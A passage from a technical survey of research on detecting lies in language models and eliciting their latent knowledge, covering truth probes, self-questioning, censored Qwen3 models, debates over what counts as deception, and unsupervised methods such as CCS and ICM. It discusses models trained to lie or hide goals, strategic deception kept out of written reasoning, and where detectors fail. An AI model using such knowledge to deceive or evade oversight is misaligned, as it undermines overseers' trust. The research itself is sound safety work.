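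After the weak results on Haiku 3.5, Wang and colleagues tried truth probes on lies from MASK and from the auditing model. The probes did poorly on the auditing model, and the researchers stopped working on them, so the study has no average for probes over the same five settings. It still supports the view that asking the model is a strong baseline that a new probe has to beat. Wang and colleagues add that their negative results may partly reflect a lack of dedicated development, and that probes have already been useful in audits of Claude models for other properties.

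One of their side results favours looking inside the model. They found a feature in Haiku 3.5 that marks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and with it they could detect every lie in the harm setting, which no other method did. But it works only for multiple-choice questions, and someone first has to know which feature to look for.

Asking a model whether it lied works surprisingly well, given that a model that lies once could presumably lie again when asked. Three of the five models had been trained to lie or to hide something, yet they often judged their own lies correctly in a new context. Wang and colleagues took this as some evidence that consistent lying may not arise easily by default, though they admit that they made little effort to build a model that would keep up its lies. Smith and colleagues are less reassured by similar behaviour. They argue that a model that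 readily admits to a lie was probably not deceiving strategically, so success with such models is little evidence of success with those that would be most dangerous.

False alarms limit this method too. On ordinary requests, most of Wang and colleagues' classifiers flagged around 5% of Claude's responses. Some of those responses did contain mistakes that the model could recognise, which the researchers count as lies. They thought the detectors could plausibly help people search large collections of transcripts, but were not confident.

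### Censored models

Models trained to lie for an experiment may lie in ways that are unusually easy to detect. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using models whose developers had, for their own reasons, trained them to give false or evasive answers. The Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They sometimes answer correctly, which suggests they have the information.

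Methods that made the models more honest gave further evidence that they already knew the facts they withheld. The smaller of two Qwen3 models normally revealed 26% of the relevant facts over ten attempts at each question. It revealed 73% after training on examples of honesty that were unrelated to China and so could not have taught it the facts.

To test lie detection, Casademunt and colleagues used 90 questions and over 1,500 facts gathered from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini. They counted a response as truthful if it contained most of the facts for its question, contradicted none of them and received a good overall score. They counted it as untruthful if it had a low score and left out at least half of the facts, whether or not it contradicted any. Some "untruthful" responses may therefore be evasive without being false. They dropped responses on which these measures disagreed, which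 removed the hardest cases.

Asking the censored model to judge a response as if another model had written it worked nearly as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini, but the results depended heavily on the form of the question. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether it had just made any inaccurate statements, it said yes more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones.

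This is also the most encouraging outside result for probes. The researchers trained them much as the Apollo team had, on 306 pairs of instructions to give accurate or inaccurate information, none of which concerned censored topics. The probe was nearly as accurate as asking the model when tested on the smaller model, with eight billion parameters, but did worse on the larger one, with 32 billion. A probe also takes much less compute, because the model doesn't have to write out a judgement. However, the researchers chose the instructions and the layer partly by how well they worked on ten sample questions about censored topics, so the probe was slightly tuned to the setting in which it was tested.

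The probe's success supports the idea that a censored model still represents its false claims as false. But the model may not intend to deceive anyone, since it may have simply learned to repeat an official account on certain subjects.

### What counts as an example of deception?

All the figures above depend on labelling responses as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough responses they can label confidently for strategic deception. Bilal Chughtai, one of the three authors, had also worked on the Apollo probe, and the paper's problem cases include the trading scenario from that work.

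Labelling errors can raise or lower an AUROC. Suppose that half of the responses labelled "deceptive" are really role-play with no intent to mislead, and that a perfect deception detector scores them the same as honest responses. The detector will always rank the truly deceptive responses above the honest ones, but will rank the role-play above them only by chance, so its AUROC will be 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75. A detector that responds only to role-play could also score 0.75. The near-perfect probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained within each dataset therefore show that the two groups of responses differ, but not that the difference is deceptiveness.

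Part of the difficulty is that deceptive behaviour can have simple causes. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs to influence what the other players believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to influence what its owner believes, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice, as in the work of Pacchiardi and colleagues, probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers would have to vary what the listener seems to believe and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

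Role-play also makes it unclear whether a model is lying. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it narrated the scene as if in a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label this a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, just as an actor doesn't lie to the audience. When they asked several models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, most found them much less plausible than prompts from actual users. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious, so the answers don't prove that the models had recognised the fiction beforehand.

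They found a similar problem in the harm scenario from Liars' Bench, which resembles the one Wang and colleagues used. The user claims to be making a biological weapon and asks for only the letter of the correct answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to mislead the user probably would not have added the explanation. Gemma may have been looking for a way to refuse while still obeying the request for a single letter. Other models may behave differently, and Gemma may have intended to deceive the user but not been capable enough to leave out the explanation.

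Finally, a prompt may change what a model represents as true. Researchers usually establish a model's belief in one conversation and call it a lie when the model contradicts that belief in another. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get the model to admit otherwise. When they told it only to pretend to be Qwen, or gave it one of the roles from MASK, it dropped the role easily. They concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed its belief about itself, in which case the model was mistaken rather than lying when it claimed to be Qwen.

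The general argument is that the label "deceptive" is a claim about beliefs and goals, and people normally infer one from the other together with behaviour. For example, we can guess what an animal believes about hidden food because we know it wants to eat. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. A wrong answer about a virus could come from a model that knows the right answer and wants to stop the user, one that is following a confusing instruction, or one that has made a mistake. In a plain conversation, there is also no separate behaviour to check the words against. Smith and colleagues think that for current models there may sometimes be no fact that settles which description is correct.

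They considered several ways round the problem. Researchers could label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. This is reliable for today's models, but it counts all unstated deception as honest, so it can't show whether a detector would catch a model that keeps its plans out of its reasoning. Researchers could also train a belief into a model, but the model might not actually hold it. Agents offer better evidence because their actions can contradict their words, though the causes of their behaviour are often harder to identify. A detector developed on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody could confirm this without good examples of strategic lies.

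The argument is strongest against using scores on MASK or the trading scenario to measure how well a detector would catch a scheming model. It is weaker against more modest uses. A developer may want to know about any false statement that a model could recognise as false, whatever the reason for it, which is why Wang and colleagues left intent out of their definition. Smith and colleagues respond that knowing a statement is false also requires a belief, so role-play and changeable beliefs cause trouble here too. Wang and colleagues largely agree that this is difficult. They checked what each model knew by removing the pressure to lie, but still could not always be confident in their labels. The censored models avoid the objection about role-play, because their prompts assign no role.

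### Misleading without lying

Smith and colleagues suggested that a detector for statements a model knows to be false could catch every case of strategic deception, arguing that a deceiver must be able to state falsehoods knowingly. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, disputes this because people often deceive without lying. In a well-known American court case, an examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself.

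Berger tested whether language models can mislead without lying, using three models with seven to nine billion parameters and 97 questions based on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences. Each question came with an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that was not false. For a question about the diet of a hippopotamus, for example, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When given two worked examples and told to mislead without lying, Gemma chose the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama for 67. Mistral chose it for 22, fewer than would be expected from guessing.

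Berger then trained truth probes on about 3,700 of Azaria and Mitchell's other sentences and applied them to all three kinds of answer. One set of probes was trained and tested on sentences presented alone, and the other on sentences presented as replies to questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that each probe flagged.

| Model | Text the probe read | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
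|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentence alone | 83.5 | 53.6 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Question and reply | 83.5 | 74.2 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Sentence alone | 79.4 | 56.7 | 27.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Question and reply | 64.9 | 82.5 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sentence alone | 83.5 | 47.4 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Question and reply | 80.4 | 63.9 | 5.2 |

The probes that read single sentences missed around half of the misleading answers, as Berger had predicted. They still caught surprisingly many, since none of these answers is false and a perfect truth probe would flag none of them. The probes flagged them at least twice as often as the honest answers, so they must respond to something besides truth, perhaps how unusual a sentence is.

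Including the question helped with all three models. Berger suggests that a false statement is easier to recognise as deceptive in a dialogue, so the probes may have learned something about deceptiveness as well. They may also have learned simply to flag irrelevant replies. In training, every reply answered its question directly, whereas a remark about predators doesn't answer a question about a hippopotamus. A probe that flagged irrelevant replies would catch many of Berger's examples, but it would also flag an honest speaker who changes the subject. In this part of the study the models only read the answers, so the probes had no deceptive intention to detect.

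Berger's objection holds for a detector that checks each statement once. It is weaker against another version that Smith and colleagues mention, in which someone questions the model afterwards and applies the detector to its replies. Mr Bronston would have had to admit it, lie or refuse to answer if the examiner had asked whether he had ever had a personal account. But the examiner would have to notice that the first answer was incomplete.

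Berger's more direct proposal is to compare what a model represents as true with what it represents its listener as believing. A response would count as deceptive if the model expected it to leave the listener with a false belief, even if the response itself was true. Earlier research has found that models represent the beliefs of others. But the comparison would catch deception only if a model uses those representations when choosing its words, and Berger acknowledges that this is uncertain.

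## Later unsupervised methods under the same tests

After these critiques appeared, researchers kept looking for ways to find truth without labels, and several tried to repair CCS. Members of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built models that give known wrong answers on cue, which let researchers test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output. Burns moved from probes to methods that train a model on labels it produced itself.

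### Other ways to train the probe

Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used statements joined by "and" to make CCS fully unsupervised, an idea that Burns and colleagues had described but not tried. They also looked for the causes of CCS's poor accuracy on autoregressive models and replicated an earlier improvement on those models. They compared probes with answers read directly from a model's middle layers to see where probes add anything.

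Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced the loss. As before, let s⁺ and s⁻ be the positions of the two halves of a contrast pair along a direction, and let E stand for the average over all pairs. Their loss rewards a large gap between the halves and penalises a midpoint far from zero:

loss = λ·E[(s⁺ + s⁻)²] − (1 − λ)·E[(s⁺ − s⁻)²]

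where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. Multiplying out the squares gives

loss = 2E[s⁺s⁻] − (1 − 2λ)·(E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²])

The first term rewards consistency, and the second rewards confidence when λ is below 0.5. At λ = 0 the method is PCA on contrast pairs, and raising λ shifts the emphasis towards consistency.

With one choice of λ, the new loss found directions much like those of CCS, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.78 between separate runs of CCS. With another choice, it was more accurate than CCS or PCA, averaging 75.6% over five datasets and three models, against 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for PCA. But Fry and colleagues used labels to choose λ, so the gain isn't unsupervised. They concluded, as Emmons had, that the contrast pairs matter more than the loss.

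Their random-probe baseline, which averaged 63.9%, is also useful because the CCS paper had none. On GPT-Neo, the only autoregressive model they tested, CCS scored 55.1% and random probes scored 56.0%, so training the probe didn't help there.

They also advised against reading the outputs of CCS as probabilities. On BoolQ's yes-no questions, probes on UnifiedQA's encoder gave much more confident outputs than probes on its decoder, but the encoder probes were right 52.3% of the time and the decoder probes 97.8%.

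### Removing a distractor by clustering

In the DeepMind experiments, CCS learned to tell "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews because the model represented the XOR of the added word and the answer word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Laurito and colleagues, proposed a way to remove such features before training the probe.

Suppose that an activation contains four numbers. The first, e, is +1 if the text ends in the answer "positive" and −1 if it ends in "negative". The second, d, is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The third, t, is +1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. The fourth is the product e·d, which represents the XOR. Ordinary normalisation leaves this product alone. Cluster normalisation removes it in four steps:

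1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. The numbers e, t and e·d have opposite signs in the two halves, so they cancel out, and only d remains.
2. Sort these averages into groups with a clustering algorithm. It doesn't need to know how many groups there are or what distinguishes them. Here it finds the "Banana" reviews and the "Shed" reviews.
3. Normalise each group separately. Every "positive" half in the "Banana" group has e·d = +1, so subtracting the group's average leaves 0. In the "Shed" group the value is −1 each time, and the subtraction again leaves 0.
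4. Train CCS or PCA on the result. Truth survives because each group contains both true and false "positive" halves.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The last two rows come from a test of prompt wording on CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions.

| Test | CCS | CCS with clustering | PCA | PCA with clustering | Supervised probe |
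|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random added words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Misconceptions, default prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Misconceptions, "professor" prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Clustering recovered more than half of the accuracy that CCS lost to the planted words and opinions. Results on five other models were similar, except that clustering made probes on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, worse in the opinion test. Clustering did not change the effect of the prompt's wording, where there is no distractor to remove. The researchers say their method cannot separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

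The method has two further weaknesses. First, it removes e·d but leaves t·d, the product of truth and the added word. A probe that read this product would have no CCS loss but would get every "Banana" review right and every "Shed" review wrong, or the reverse. Second, a review's sentiment is the same in both halves of its pair, so it could remain in the average, as the added word does. If the algorithm grouped the reviews by sentiment, the "positive" halves in each group would be all true or all false, and the normalisation would remove truth too. Laurito and colleagues assumed that the averages contain no such information, which they said seems to hold in practice but may need further study.

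The researchers could not replicate the experiment on Alice's bias against companies. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes gave the correct topic even without clustering, and none followed Alice's bias. The model's own answers about companies did follow it, and their accuracy fell from 96% to 39%. The researchers thought the difference was most likely due to model size, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters. The result weakens the evidence that CCS finds a character's point of view. It also shows probes staying accurate while a prompt changes the model's output.

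### Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

A prompt may or may not cause a model to answer wrongly, and the experimenter has little control over the errors it causes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) instead uses models trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name is "Bob". The experimenters therefore know both the true answer and the answer the model has learned to give.

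They wrote 12 datasets, each with its own rule for Bob's mistakes:

| Task | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the first digit of the result is one too high |
| Is this city the regional capital? | Yes, if it is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes, if it lies east of Greenwich |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
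| Does one sentence contradict another? | Yes, if the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |

For example, Alice answers "False" to "30 + 12 = 52" and Bob answers "True". Bob's wrong answers are plausible mistakes rather than simply the opposite of the right ones, so a probe cannot recover the truth by reversing his answers. Mallen and colleagues trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, producing 96 quirky models.

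They also ranked the questions by difficulty, for example by the size of the numbers in a sum, and called the easiest quarter "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". The main test trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and applied them to hard questions in Bob's. This imitates the case where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions and the model may be untruthful on the others.

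The correct answer and what the model is about to say are the same in Alice's contexts but differ in Bob's, so a probe trained in Alice's contexts can learn either. The experimenters used two AUROC scores as reference points. The floor was the score of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, measured against the truth (0.53). The ceiling was the score of a supervised probe in Alice's contexts (0.87 on hard questions). The table gives the percentage of the gap between floor and ceiling that each probe recovered, averaged over models and datasets.

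| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All questions, unlabelled, to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89 | 75 | – |
| CCS | 66 | 54 | 15 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66 | 54 | 36 |

The supervised probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, although it had never seen a prompt with Bob's name or a question that hard. This is the best evidence that a model can hold a representation of the truth that doesn't depend on context. Burns and colleagues' misleading prefix had seriously affected only one model, and the reason for its errors was unclear. In Mallen and colleagues' test the errors were deliberate, so a probe that tracked the coming output would have failed visibly, as some probes on late layers did. Probes on the middle layers transferred best. To find such a layer without any data from Bob's contexts,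 Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest one at which a probe's advantage over guessing is at least 95% of its highest value in the training context.

In the reverse experiment, probes trained to predict Bob's answers in his own contexts did not switch to the model's output in Alice's contexts either. The model therefore seems to represent Bob's mistaken view even when it is answering as Alice. This supports the DeepMind researchers' suspicion that a model may represent several points of view at once, and that the labels determined which one the supervised probes read.

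Burns had defended CCS by telling Roger that someone who wanted answers to superhuman questions could include those questions in the unlabelled training data. The last column of the table is relevant to this defence. The two unsupervised probes, CCS and PCA, did much worse when Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, than when they trained them only on Alice's easy questions. Mallen and colleagues concluded that CCS and PCA gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. One likely cause of the worse results is that Bob's answers give the probe a competing feature to find.

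The unsupervised probes rarely followed the model's output, and those that did well in Alice's contexts nearly always did well in Bob's. Supervised probes were less predictable, because one that was very accurate in training could still follow the output later. But the unsupervised probes were less accurate to begin with and more sensitive to wording. When the experimenters phrased each question in one of at least ten different styles, the gap recovered on Mistral-7B fell from 67% to −1% for CCS and from 59% to 6% for PCA, but only from 87% to 83% for logistic regression on contrast pairs. The unsupervised probes regained much of this loss when the experimenters put the varied text inside a standard format that ended by asking whether the statement was correct.

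Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without extracting the true ones. They recorded the outputs of probes on every layer for each of Alice's easy questions, then built a detector that measured how far a new question's outputs lay from this pattern. With the best probes, the detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95, although they had given it no untruthful examples. It did worst on the datasets where the model had barely learned to treat the two names differently, which suggests that it was not reacting only to the name.

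### How far the quirky results extend

The training changed the models only slightly, by adding small adjustments to their weights, and the original knowledge may have survived simply because nothing in the training required its removal. When all the weights were trained instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap, down from 76% (Pythia 12B was left out of this comparison), so the result doesn't depend entirely on the training method. Still, each model had learned only two points of view on one narrow task, and a name in every prompt showed which point of view applied.

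Ordinary language models have absorbed the views of a vast number of people. Mallen and colleagues thought it implausible that a model represents, in most contexts, what Jennifer Aniston knows, because an activation can hold only limited information. Quirky models can't settle whether the truth has a privileged place among all these views, since their training assigned the correct answers to Alice. A model could also use one untruthful method everywhere that agrees with the truth on every question people can check, which would leave no truthful contexts in which to train a probe. Truth probes also did poorly on Anthropic's model that had learned to hide a goal, which is another reason not to assume that the transfer seen in quirky models will occur in others.

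### Adding paraphrases

EleutherAI also used the quirky models to test VINC-S, its own successor to CCS. VINC-S starts from PCA on contrast pairs and, to keep a statement's score stable when it is reworded, penalises directions along which the scores of its paraphrases vary a lot. It can also use labels, by rewarding directions that separate the average true statement from the average false one.

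Each requirement corresponds to a matrix, so the best direction w maximises

wᵀ(αA_confidence + βA_invariance + γA_consistency + σA_supervision)w

where the four constants set the weight of each requirement and w has length 1. The solution is the leading eigenvector of the matrix in brackets, which a computer can find directly. Unlike CCS, the method has no random starting point and always gives the same answer.

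EleutherAI described the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful. With standardised wording, the best settings had an average AUROC of 0.648 across all layers when moving from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. The difference between the average true and false activations reached 0.63, and PCA reached 0.611. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly, if at all. Rewarding variance helped, although the team had suspected it would be useless because it has no connection with logic. Rewarding consistency under negation made the results worse.

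Even a larger gain would not have resolved the main objection, because the opinion of a person who judges every paraphrase the same way also passes this test.

### Labels that predict one another

In December 2023, Burns and others published work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels and checks whether it becomes more accurate than those labels. Paraphrase invariance did not help in that setting either. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, 2025) presents a method that uses no outside labels, and describes it as a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation in which the weak supervision is ignored.

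They also relate it to CCS, which performed much worse than supervised methods. They attribute this to the prominent features that the DeepMind researchers described, and they address it by also requiring the labels to predict one another.

The method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), doesn't read activations. It gives each example in a dataset a label, such as "True" or "False", and scores the whole set:

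score = α·(sum of log P(label | its example and all other labelled examples)) − number of contradictions

P is the probability the model assigns to a label when its prompt contains the other labelled examples, and α balances the two parts. If the labels follow a concept the model has learned, the model can predict each one from the rest, and the score is high. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the second part counts contradictions, such as two different answers to a sum both labelled "True".

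Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method runs a search that starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score improves. To avoid getting stuck early, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but it does this less often as the search goes on. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

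ICM has no separate sign choice, because the model already associates the words "True" and "False" with meanings. For example, the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" are equally consistent whether both are labelled true or both are labelled false, but the model assigns a higher probability to labelling both true.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels, models trained on reference labels, and the best CCS probe from any layer.

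| Task | ICM | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Guessing the gender of a blog's author | 79.7 | 80.5 | – |

Each reference label for Alpaca came from a single human annotator, whose judgements are noisy. On the last task, people were right only 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that its users lack. The comparison with CCS is somewhat uneven because ICM trains the whole model, while CCS trains only a small classifier. Still, gaps of 10 to 28 points are large for data with no planted distractor. On other data without one, Fry and colleagues' loss beat CCS by less than five points on average, even with labels to help choose λ.

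Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. They had earlier reported a clearer advantage for an assistant built on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

In a task designed to be impossible, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing about the model's idea of a good poem would lead it to that rule. Like CCS, then, ICM finds concepts that are already salient to the model. Logical consistency does little except stop ICM from giving every example the same label. Removing it lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca, ICM then nearly always gave every example the same label.

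*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory of why such methods work. It defines the most coherent set of behaviours as the one with the shortest description, given what the model learned in its original training, and compares favouring short descriptions to the penalties that prevent overfitting. This may explain the methods' high accuracy on standard tasks, but it gives no reason to expect true answers where a popular error is simpler for the model to describe.

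### Three challenges and two hopes

The tasks in the ICM paper had favourable conditions much like those in the CCS paper. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed three of these conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Roger, who reanalysed CCS in 2023 and co-wrote the ICM paper, also worked on this study.

The researchers tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels examples repeatedly with its own previous labels in the prompt. Bootstrapped prompting is related to ICM but takes less compute, and earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested easy-to-hard probes, which were trained on easy labelled statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" in the hope that they would work on harder material. All the models were versions of Llama 3.1 that had not been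 trained as assistants.

**Salient features other than truth.** Each maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the researchers added a feature to one of them at random. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with that solution, most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly reduced accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The loss therefore depended on how salient the feature was to the model.

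Two other datasets contained distractors that nobody had planted. LIAR consists of political statements labelled for accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. With prompts about accuracy, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better than accuracy. Civil Comments consists of reader comments labelled for toxicity, sexual explicitness and other features. With prompts about explicitness, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The "Banana" experiments left doubt about whether ordinary data can contain distractors strong enough to mislead the methods, and these results show that it can.

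**Unbalanced training data** had a less regular effect. CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct maths solutions than when trained on balanced data. They did as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions, which surprised the researchers because normalisation should remove the truth signal in both cases.

A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which was not trained on these sequences, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. The unsupervised methods did badly even with balanced data, partly because they picked up features such as text length.

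**Questions without a definite answer.** The third dataset mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, on which a good method should be uncertain. The researchers measured what share of the variation in the scores came from the maths solutions. This share would be near 100% if a method gave firm answers to maths and neutral scores to politics, and about 50% if it was equally firm on both. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that judged the maths well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a web version of the study, reports that bootstrapped prompting came to label all the politically liberal answers as correct. Mixing such different kinds of text is artificial, and some methods learned only to tell maths from politics.

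Canavan and colleagues tested two approaches, combining many unsupervised predictors and mixing unsupervised training with easy labelled data. For the first, they added up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions, reversing any that disagreed with the running total on more than half of the examples. For the second, they trained one probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. A third method combined the two approaches by giving more weight to the directions that did best on the easy labels.

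Combining PCA directions was the only approach that avoided political leaning on LIAR, but it didn't avoid toxicity on Civil Comments. No method did reliably well on all three challenges. The study did not retrain any model the way ICM does, and it tried cluster normalisation on only some of the datasets.

The third version resembles Burns's 2022 proposal for picking the truth out of a few candidate features. Its extra information came from simple comparisons of numbers, which were not always enough to choose the right candidate. Canavan and colleagues could see the errors only because they had kept labels for testing, so such failures would go unnoticed on tasks that people can't check.
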